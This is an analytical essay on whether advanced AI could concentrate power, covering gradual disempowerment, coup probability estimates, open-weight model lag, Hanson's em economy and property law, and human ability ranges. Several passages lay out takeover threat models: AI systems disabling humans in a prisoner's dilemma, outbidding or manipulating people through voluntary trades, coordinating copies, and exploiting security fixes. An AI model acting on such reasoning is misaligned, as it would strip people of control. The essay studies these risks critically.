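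People with no economic value would still have votes, and they could vote to tax the owners of the machines. This seems to be the best reason to expect existing democracies to last for a while. In the longer run, their survival depends on whether those who control the machines keep respecting elections once they no longer need the voters. Changes in weapons have shifted the balance of power between elites and everyone else before. On one account of ancient history, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantry armies, and power then spread more widely. But such changes took centuries, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a modern constitution might fail.

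In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests a more hopeful possibility, that cheap AI could help citizens check politicians' claims and compare them with their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would make voters harder to fool. But it helps them only while politicians need their votes, so it is a better answer to bad campaigning than to the loss of bargaining power. Page also describes a darker scenario that resembles the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*.

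An optimist could also say that machines would make the economy so productive that a tiny share of the output would keep everyone comfortable. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, described such a world in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Because they are getting richer, most voters don't object.

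People living on handouts could do nothing if the handouts stopped. Like the weak creatures in Hume's example, they would keep their possessions only as long as the strong allowed it. How bad this would be is debatable, since many people today have little influence over foreign policy and would gladly be much richer.

Drago and Laine's forecast also assumes that humans would still own the machines. *Dos Capital* challenges the same assumption in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that if machines can replace all labour, investments keep earning high returns and little wealth is redistributed, inequality will grow without limit, and the Gini coefficient will approach 1, the value it would have if one person owned everything. *Dos Capital* accepts that this conclusion follows, but asks why people should be expected to keep their property,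 or any real control over it, when machines outthink them. If AI systems can own capital, the systems that invest best may end up with most of it.

### Losing influence without anyone planning it

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose power even if no AI system rebels and no person tries to take over. They examine the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people in order to run. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

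The American economy depends heavily on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. Someone who wants a cup of coffee can usually get one because she has money to spend, and she has money because somebody will pay for her work. If AI does the work, by default the money goes elsewhere and businesses no longer have a reason to supply her with coffee.

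Nobody has to want this result. A manager hands decisions to an AI system because competitors have done so and checking every decision would slow the firm down. Employing a person also brings payroll taxes, a minimum wage and safety rules, while using a machine brings few such costs. Students stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes it harder to keep using people even for work they might have done better. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

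Kulveit and colleagues think that culture could drift in the same way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a creed that destroyed its believers tended to die with them. If machines can write, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful creed might survive whatever it does to people. An early example they give is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Companies trained later models on data that included news stories and posts about Sydney, and a few lines of text can now make some unrelated models behave like it. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence for such a large claim.

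Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a severe one. In the milder outcome, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic decisions falls towards zero. They compare this with some Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences for their art but little influence over the states around them. In the severe outcome, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford to live in an economy that looks extremely prosperous.

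Gradual disempowerment can happen without concentrating power. If millions of AI systems ran the economy and none of them could decide much alone, humans would have lost power, but no person or machine would have gained control. This difference affects which remedies would help. Breaking up a dominant company might stop its owner from becoming a ruler, but it could speed up gradual disempowerment if the smaller firms competed harder and automated faster.

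Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice they were losing influence and act to stop it. They reply that when people lose influence in one system, they become less able to protect it in the others. For example, people might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from automation would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion, and would then grow richer still.

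The reply is plausible, but it isn't enough to prove Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion. Democracies have overcome rich industries before, including when they banned lead from petrol and restricted smoking. Those campaigns took decades, during which the public kept its votes and its economic importance. People will probably have time to react if automation takes fifty years, but if most of it happens in ten, they may lose their bargaining power before they agree on how to use it.

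It is less clear why obedient machines would leave all humans powerless. A woman who owns shares in a company still owns them after an obedient AI system takes over its management, and she can tell the system to stop or to build a hospital. If AI systems do what their owners want, the gradual process seems more likely to end with a small class of powerful owners, much as Drago and Laine fear. Kulveit and colleagues answer that machines will act too fast and on too large and complex a scale for people to oversee, and that owners who insist on control will lose to those who do not. They therefore think making each AI system obey its designers is not enough.

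That answer is convincing for day-to-day decisions. Shareholders already leave those to managers, but can still vote on a merger or sack the board. They would lose power altogether only if they could no longer tell what the company was doing, or if companies whose owners asked for something other than growth soon went out of business. Strong competition could drive those companies out of business even if their machines were perfectly obedient. A few dominant firms would face less pressure and could do as their owners wished. The weak competition that protects people from gradual disempowerment may therefore also help a small group to rule them.

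Another criticism is that AI progress might slow before humans lose control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. Progress could be disrupted because data centres and chip factories need steady power, long supply chains and a great deal of money, and because mass unemployment could lead to riots, falling consumer demand or a hostile government. However, an interruption would not necessarily restore people's influence, and a frightened government might take emergency powers that made a coup easier.

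### How likely it is that a few people take control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates the probability of many of these possibilities. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

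The 23% estimate is conditional on both assumptions. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that both were true would put the probability of this danger at about 12%, plus whatever chance there is of a few people taking control without superintelligence or with less reliable machines. The estimate also covers only control by 25 people or fewer, so it excludes a ruling class of several thousand owners and an economy that no human controlled. The remaining 77% therefore includes some outcomes that most people would dislike very much, while the 23% includes rulers who treat everyone well.

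Most of the risk involves a head of government, and there are two largest routes. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its leader would already have few domestic opponents able to stop him, so an advantage over other countries might be enough. In the other, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. The politician has legal authority over the army and the government's agencies, and the company has the machines.

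Routes involving the leader of an AI company come to only about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government can notice the company's growing power and is strong enough to step in. A government can arrest executives, seize computers or cut off a data centre's electricity. Even a very rich company would find these measures hard to resist while soldiers and police still obeyed the state.

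The government's advantage depends on its seeing the danger in time, which secret loyalties would prevent. The government may also come to need the company. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, an essay from 2026, describes a market that two firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, had begun to dominate. It suggests that cybersecurity could strengthen their position, because anyone attacked with a very capable AI model needs one at least as good for defence. It adds that Google and Chinese developers might still catch up. If they do not, a government that relied on one of the two leaders to protect its networks would hesitate to shut that company down. The 8% looks too low if such dependence becomes common, but reasonable if governments keep several suppliers and people who can inspect what they buy.

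These figures are one person's judgement. Nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that the estimates mix gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can keep someone's beliefs consistent, but it adds no evidence about the world. Small changes also have large effects when a forecast multiplies the chances of several steps. Nobody can judge the chance of a president using robot soldiers against a parliament to within ten percentage points, yet raising each of three steps from 50% to 60% raises the result from 12.5% to almost 22%.

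The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because it rests on checkable facts, such as who commands the army and who can cut off the electricity. It also gives a reason to watch governments and AI companies together, because a company leader who knows that the government could stop him has a strong motive to make a deal with its leader.

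## The view that power would stay spread out

A small group with obedient machines could rule only if everyone else lacked machines good enough to resist with. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks new technology becomes cheap too quickly for that to happen. The economist Robin Hanson expects a great many competing minds, which would uphold property law because they needed it themselves. Other critics doubt that greater intelligence brings greater power. Each of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

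### Technology that soon reaches everyone

In 2011 a high-school student, David Gonzalez, wrote to Kurzweil that he feared a split between people who could afford to upgrade themselves and people who lacked even drinking water. Kurzweil replied that the price of information technology halves every year, and that a child in Africa with a smartphone already had access to more information than the president of the United States had fifteen years earlier (*Will human intelligence amplification widen the divide between ‘haves’ and ‘have nots’?*, Gonzalez and Kurzweil, 2011).

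Kurzweil gave much the same answer three years later to Joseph Ting, a public health academic, in *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014). He said that only the rich can afford a technology at first, when it works badly, and that by the time it works well it is almost free. Ting accepted this about phones in general but pointed out that the newest iPhone was still far better than the cheap handset an average buyer in sub-Saharan Africa could afford. He expected the same gap to persist in enhancement while both the best and the cheapest versions improved every year.

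Other transhumanists, who favour using technology to raise human abilities beyond their natural limits, have applied Kurzweil's reasoning to uploads. In an essay on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt asks why copied minds should be the one technology that doesn't spread. Companies have already created new forms of life, such as bacteria that make ingredients for medicines, and these quickly benefited far more people than just the rich. But the companies supplied only the medicine and kept the bacteria and the factories. If AI spreads in the same way, nearly everyone will be able to use it, but a few firms will still set the terms.

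Phones are also a rather easy case, because a much better mind might well help someone win a lawsuit in a way that a better phone would not. Kurzweil's rule also fits software better than brains. A program costs almost nothing to copy, but an implant requires a surgeon and a hospital bed, and neither has been halving in price.

### Cheap AI in 2026

The price of using AI models has fallen even faster than Kurzweil's rule predicts. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. In 2023, processing a million tokens (the small units of text that models work with) cost about $20 on a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2026, similar performance cost about $0.40. Halving every year would have cut the price to an eighth in that time, but it fell to a fiftieth.

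The best models have spread quickly too. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the leading closed models by four months on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

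The lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap in general ability as slightly wider than in October 2025. The followers are close, but it is unclear whether the gap is narrowing.

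How much a few months matter depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla also estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a human expert. On this measure the closed models' ability doubled every 5.5 months, and the open ones were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If ability keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

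leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time),

which for these figures is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That is a modest advantage. But if the leaders' ability came to double every month while the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 21. The followers would probably speed up as well, since they could use AI in their own research, but a lag that has been harmless so far might not remain so.

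Running the model also takes hardware that most people don't have. Tom's Hardware puts Kimi K3, an earlier version of the Chinese model, at about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. On one index, the leading model scored about 63, and the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower. Most people will therefore rent even an "open" model from somebody with a data centre. They are still safer than the customers of a closed model, because many firms can offer the same open model, so no single firm can cut them off.

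For many purposes, last spring's best model is good enough. It can explain a lease or check a diagnosis as well as it did then, even if the leading developers have since released better ones. But the outcome of a contest depends on how good the other side's model is and how many copies they can afford to run. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, and in a shortage the richest buyers could take most of the computing power. Someone who can run a million copies of a model has an advantage over someone who has the same model but can't run as many.

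Cheap models may do more to preserve the kind of equality Hobbes described, in which even the weakest could kill the strongest, than to preserve equality of wealth. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A group that can do this can retaliate, unlike the weak creatures in Hume's example. But being able to do damage is much less than having a say in government, and frightened citizens may well want a stronger ruler to protect them.

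Kurzweil's argument is therefore a good response to the fear that only billionaires will have clever machines, but a weaker one to the fear of a coup, because a coup can be over in a few days, well within a four-month lead.

### Competing uploads and their laws

Hanson has described a society of uploads in more detail than anyone else. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he assumed that engineers would learn to copy a brain before they could design an equally capable AI. Copying would require good models of brain cells but no theory of thought, just as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding how the software works. AI has since advanced far faster than uploading, so this order of events now looks unlikely. But much of his reasoning about competition and law applies to any large population of minds that can be copied.

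He starts with a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because the copy could earn a living and would find life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. If a few lawyers think this way and nobody stops them, they will keep making copies until the fee for drawing up a contract falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

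In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends this to a whole economy. "Em", short for brain emulation, is his word for an upload. He expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware, and most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. The economy might double every few weeks.

Ems' wages would be much more equal than people's are today, because almost all ems would earn close to subsistence. But clans, firms and cities would differ far more in size than families, firms and cities do now. Ems that run on faster hardware would have higher status, and since speeds would cluster at a few levels, something like a class system would form.

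Wealth would probably become more unequal as well. In *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson uses a power law, under which the number of people richer than x is proportional to 1/x^a. He puts a at about 1.4 for wealth today, which means that about one in 25 people above a given high level of wealth has at least ten times that level. With indefinite lifespans, he expects a to fall to 1, which would raise the proportion to one in ten and give the very rich a larger share of total wealth.

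Hanson nevertheless thinks that probably no single person, clan, firm, city or nation would hold more than a third of the total for its kind, which would leave room for strong competition. This is not very reassuring, because his own data on consumer brands include one with 75% of its market. Even if he is right about the limit, very few could still run the world, since three clans with a third each would only have to agree with one another. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, because a leader could think faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies of himself in posts that require trust.

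### Why the strong might respect the property of the weak

Ordinary humans could not earn wages in Hanson's world, but they could live on what they owned. Their total wealth would grow quickly even as their share of the world's wealth fell. He compares them with retired people today, whom workers could easily rob but almost never rob. A review on Econlib (2016) objected that ems who worked for bare subsistence while humans lived on investments would dominate humans no more than workers dominate shareholders. That comparison is fair about who gets the income, but shareholders rely on courts and police, and in Hanson's world the judges and police officers would probably be ems.

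The argument therefore depends on why the ems would leave humans' property alone. In 1994 Hanson argued that short people don't band together to kill all the tall people partly because blond people might be next, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted ems to live, work and borrow money among ordinary people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares humans' position to choosing a foreign country to retire to. A sensible retiree cares less about whether the locals share her values than about whether they will steal from her. He thinks humans would be safest if machines settled disputes with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

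*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes the mechanism that Hanson mostly leaves out. Suppose there are many agents and none is stronger than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, until another coalition forms and does the same to some of its members. Under law, a large majority commits in advance to siding with the victim. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority must then persuade most of the powerful to change sides at about the same time, and each one he approaches has a reason to report him. Even those who would gain from the robbery have to worry that they could be robbed next.

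This argument does not require anyone to be kind, which makes it much more useful for machine minds than an appeal to compassion. It also does not require humans to be strong, as long as enough strong agents keep one another in check. But it fails if a handful of agents hold most of the power, because a handful can conspire far more easily than millions. It also fails if the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. If every machine expects the others to side against humans, none has to fear punishment for joining in. And machines that robbed only humans could regard the theft as a special case that put no machine at risk.

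In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive uses Alaska as a modern example of why a stronger group might leave a weaker group's property alone. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take about a trillion dollars' worth of Alaskan property and win any war that followed. He argues that they refrain mainly because people would then fear for their own property and stop working and investing. He admits that this would not restrain a single AI that had become more powerful than everyone else, but he puts the chance of the sudden software-driven progress that might produce one at only 5–10%.

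Guive's own historical examples are less reassuring than Alaska. The Cherokees had taken up modern farming and signed treaties with the United States, yet in the 1830s the government took their land and sent them west. Guive replies that this also hurt Americans, since other tribes then had less reason to trust their offers. But that harm did not prevent the removal, and white Americans went on trusting their own property rights. Because the line between the two groups was clear, the government could rob one while the other's property stayed secure, which is what the argument from law gives reason to fear.

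AI systems also have little to lose under present law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that humans and advanced AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, as companies can, so that both sides would gain from keeping the peace. Owning property might well make a violent takeover less attractive to AI systems, but it could also hasten the peaceful takeover that *Dos Capital* describes.

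### Losing everything without being robbed

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reply to Hanson that respect for property would not be enough. A much cleverer machine could sell people addictive products, or lead them through a series of trades that each looked reasonable but together left them with almost nothing, and every step would be voluntary and lawful. Machines that understood human psychology well could also spread values that shifted power to themselves, much as advertising already gives people ideals that make them unhappy.

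Ordinary competition could do similar harm without any trickery. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. This is a good answer to economists who say that machines will always gain by trading with people. It is a weaker answer to Hanson, who already assumes that human labour will be worthless and expects people to live on their savings. Horses had no savings, so the comparison fits people who own nothing, and most countries have a great many of them.

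Savings also offer limited protection. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson grants that other people's richer descendants might outbid one's own for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, but argues that modest savings and secure property would keep many descendants alive. That seems right for a family that owns farmland, but one with money in the bank would be less secure if machines bid up the price of land and energy.

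Fair taxes might also work against humans. Hanson notes in *Em Redistribution* that typical ems would be poorer than the poorest humans, so a welfare system that treated everyone alike would take money from humans and give it to ems. It might even require a human on benefits to become an em, because ems cost less to support.

People could use their own loyal machines to check every contract, and cheap models make this more plausible than it was in 2015. It would probably stop crude fraud. But the machine would have to be nearly as clever as the other side, so people who can't afford the best model might not be protected. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that enforcement would itself need AI systems with the right values, since machines would eventually become too powerful for humans to police. If they are right, law cannot fully replace good values, because somebody has to want to enforce it.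 A self-interested machine might enforce the law against theft because that law protects its own property, but it has no such reason to protect humans from bad bargains.

The retirement Hanson imagines for humans would also have to last longer than it seems. He suggests that the whole em era might take only a year or two of calendar time. But a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so the ems would experience a thousand years or more. Humans would be relying on legal promises being kept throughout that em history, with hardly any time to read about the changes.

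### Whether intelligence brings power

Much of the fear of superintelligence rests on a comparison with other animals. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed humans' dominance to a fairly small improvement in their brains over those of other apes. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's reply that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom thinks a supercomputer might compare to us as we compare to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't stop the mouse from living its life.

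David Chapman makes a related objection in *Better without AI*. He says that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because cultures evolved rather than because people were born smarter. The industrial revolution almost certainly had nothing to do with a rise in innate intelligence either.

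Chapman overstates the early weakness of humans. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion pointed out that Stone Age people used fire, clothing and stone tools to spread over most of the planet, which chimpanzees never did. But Chapman is right that the largest gains came very late, and that a person born 20,000 years ago with a modern brain could not have built a steam engine. Intelligence seems to have been necessary for human power but far from sufficient.

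That conclusion is not very reassuring about machines. Another comment in the same discussion suggests that if people became powerful by storing knowledge and passing it on, minds that could do this far better might become more powerful still. Early humans had to accumulate their culture from nothing, whereas an AI system learns from much of what humanity has written, and its copies can share discoveries without years of schooling. The long delay between the appearance of human brains and human power is therefore weak evidence about how long machines would take to become powerful.

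*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* makes the same objection using examples from politics instead of prehistory. It argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. An American president's power comes from the hundreds of millions of people who accept his government's authority, and hardly at all from his skill at abstract reasoning. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Blay Whitby's similar observation that, historically, the cleverest people have not consistently acquired the most authority.

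The essay allows that intelligence matters for whole societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire. The essay concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist way, and that no single AI will outthink the world. This makes a lone scheming genius less plausible, but it does not show that power would stay spread out, because there could be very few such firms.

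Some people replying to the essay use its point about societies to argue against it. A human leader has to bring together people with different skills and aims, so he must keep their trust, and they can desert him. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay argues that thousands of nearly identical instances of one AI could pursue a shared goal without that bargaining. One system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, which hardly any human does. On this view, a single AI is already something like a society and would have the advantages that Britain had and Trevithick lacked.

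This reply is convincing about the trouble leaders have with their followers, but less convincing about everything else leaders need. Copies given different work may come to want different things, and Hanson himself expects clans of uploads to put considerable effort into preventing quarrels among their members. Even perfect agreement among the copies would not make anyone else obey them. They would still need electricity, chips and repairs, and as long as people provide these, people can refuse to. The copies could get around a refusal by working for a leader whom people already obey, but they would then be relying on that leader's authority to get what they could not get through intelligence alone.

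## How wide the range of human ability is

Hibbard's argument depends on people being close in ability. If people already differed enormously and still shared power, much cleverer minds would be less of a threat to that arrangement. Writers disagree about how much people differ partly because some compare people's brains, some compare what people produce, and others ask whether people can understand one another.

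### The village idiot and Einstein

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for a narrow range in *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. His own line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, and continues far beyond them. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky argues that Einstein's genes gave him at most minor improvements to the same brain design, too small for a chimpanzee to tell which man was the genius.

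When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had reserved that end of the line for the planet-sized brains of science fiction. He admits that stories are not evidence, but he has a better reason to think there is room above Einstein. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over food, and even with trillions of synapses they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. A mind designed for physics could probably do it much better than a human brain can.

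That is a good argument that far more capable minds are possible. It is weaker evidence that people are close in ability, because Yudkowsky's line shows distances between brain designs, and brains of the same design might perform very differently.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar comparison between the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but someone looking at their brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose. Bostrom argues that humans form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The comparison works well for his main purpose, which was to warn that an AI might have motives unlike any human's, but it is less useful as a guide to ability. He concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can have profound effects. For example, a fault in a single gene can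 leave a person with severe difficulty speaking.

### What Kasparov shared with everyone else

Hibbard judged how similar people are in intelligence by which human skills were hard to build into computers. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, so by 2005 computers had matched the skill that distinguished him from other people. But they were still far from matching the skills he shared with everyone, and Hibbard concluded that differences in intelligence among humans are "mostly at the margins". In 2008 he identified the shared skills as language and movement. On this view, a champion's talent is a small addition to an enormous ability that people don't notice because everyone has it.

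The part about language is now out of date, since chatbots have conversed fluently for several years. Movement has stayed difficult for machines longer. But the comparison is still fairly accurate as history. Machines learned to chat about 25 years after they beat the world chess champion, although nearly every four-year-old can chat.

The difficulty of automating a skill is still an unreliable guide to how much people differ in it. By the 1970s, pocket calculators could do arithmetic better than anyone, but this did not narrow the gap between an accountant and someone who cannot work out a percentage, or make it matter less to a person choosing a loan.

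### Why similar brains can perform differently

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that similar brains prove very little about ability. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which somebody could fix in an afternoon. It already contains nearly all of the design work that went into getting from the first car that could do two miles an hour to a working rocket car, which took something like two centuries.

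Human brains may vary for a similar reason. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect thinking, people will differ noticeably in intelligence even though their brains share a design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can look much like a living one. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this supported her point, because clever and less clever brains also differ in ways their structure does not reveal.

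Her argument shows only that human abilities could differ widely. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers evidence that they do. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the largest group. Everyone in these comparisons was good enough to enter the contest or get the job, so the gap across the whole population is presumably wider. AI Impacts grants that nobody knows how much of the gap comes from general intelligence and how much from training or persistence.

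### How long machines took to pass us

AI Impacts has used the progress of AI to gauge the range of human ability. If the range were narrow, a program that could just beat a beginner should soon be able to beat the champion. In board games this took decades. AI Impacts reports that chess programs needed about 50 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. For English draughts, AI Impacts (2020) gives more than 30 years. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) also gives more than 30 years, ending in 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) reports that programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a war game released in 1998.

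Programs that recognise objects in photographs, by contrast, took much longer to reach the human range than to cross it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that they took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, and only three more to match a trained one.

Progress in language looks more like progress with photographs than progress in chess. The first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, dates from 1966 and mostly turned people's own statements back into questions. Machines then spent more than half a century below the level of ordinary conversation, but passed through much of the human range in a few years. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, and that its successor GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored in about the top tenth. Critics later pointed out that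 the comparison group seemed to include many people retaking the exam after failing it, which would make GPT-4's rank lower, though the jump between the two models was still large.

Progress in mathematics was nearly as fast. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten answers right when adding two five-digit numbers. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since proved results that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Starting from GPT-3 makes the progress look faster, because other software could already add perfectly. But no earlier program could read an unfamiliar olympiad problem in English and write out a proof, and general-purpose models went from failing at addition to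 doing this in about five years.

These recent cases fit Yudkowsky's picture better than the board games do. However, the number of years AI takes to cross the human range is a poor measure of how wide that range is, because it also depends on how hard people are trying. For decades, a handful of people with slow computers worked on each chess program, whereas AI companies in the 2020s spent billions of dollars on language models. A lone programmer with a 1970s computer would not have crossed the human range in mathematics even in fifty years.

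The psychiatrist Scott Alexander was convinced by Yudkowsky's argument, and then also by the record of slow progress in chess. He considers several ways to reconcile them in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He begins with Grace's point about mutations, which he says explains why people differ, but not why their differences should look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

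Another possibility is that people play chess with brains built for something else. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks that performs a couple of operations a second. Most chess players may be using their brains in this roundabout way, while masters have found a way to use more of their brains' power directly. But Alexander doubted this explanation. Driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains do best, yet self-driving cars at the time seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

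A machine could also land in the human range by being far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has excellent reflexes but may handle ice badly. Alexander accepted that this happens, but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, so they don't hold them for tasks like adding up a spreadsheet. The board-game records are less impressive for the same reason, since they come from tasks that people found interesting to watch machines struggle with.

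Recent AI systems also have uneven abilities, so they have no single place on a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. In 2024, for example, chatbots that could pass law exams still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

Alexander finally suggests that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are huge. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Machines would then take a long time to cross the human range. But evolution would also have raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to make bigger. If he is right, a wide human range is no reason to worry less about much more intelligent minds.

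His evidence for this is thin, as he more or less admits. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The range among the men was 450 cubic centimetres, and the gap between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain was 550. Those differences are similar, but brain size predicts intelligence only weakly among people.

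### The distance above the best humans

Most of this evidence compares the human range with the distance below it, down to a mouse or a program that can barely play. AI Impacts explicitly leaves aside how far intelligence might extend above humans, but Hibbard called people roughly equal in comparison with the levels that machines would reach. Einstein could be far more intelligent than the village idiot, and the gap between them could still be small compared with the distance from either of them to those machines.

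Chess gives one of the few chances to compare the two distances. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player is rated d points above another, then

stronger player's expected score ÷ weaker player's expected score = 10^(d ÷ 400).

AI Impacts puts chess beginners at an Elo rating of about 800 and world champions at about 2,800. With a gap that large, the champion should score 100,000 points in games for every one the beginner scores. The best programs are rated around 3,600 on lists that compare computers with one another. Those lists don't match human ratings exactly, but if they are roughly right, the best program should outscore the champion by about 100 to one, which puts the champion much closer to the program than to the beginner.

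Superintelligence could still be much better than people at some things. There is a limit to how well a game can be played. Researchers solved draughts in 2007, and no mind can improve on the perfect play they found. Nobody knows of a similar limit in engineering or military strategy. Elo ratings also exaggerate small differences in skill because they depend only on who wins, and a sprinter who is always 1% faster than her rival will win every race.

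### Why an IQ score cannot settle it

An IQ score measures how a person ranks among people of the same age, but not how large the differences in ability between them are, because the test's designers choose the spread of scores in advance. They give the test to a large sample of people, rank the results by age group, and convert the ranks into scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115. If the real differences between people shrank by half, the designers would rescale the test and the same share would still score in that range.

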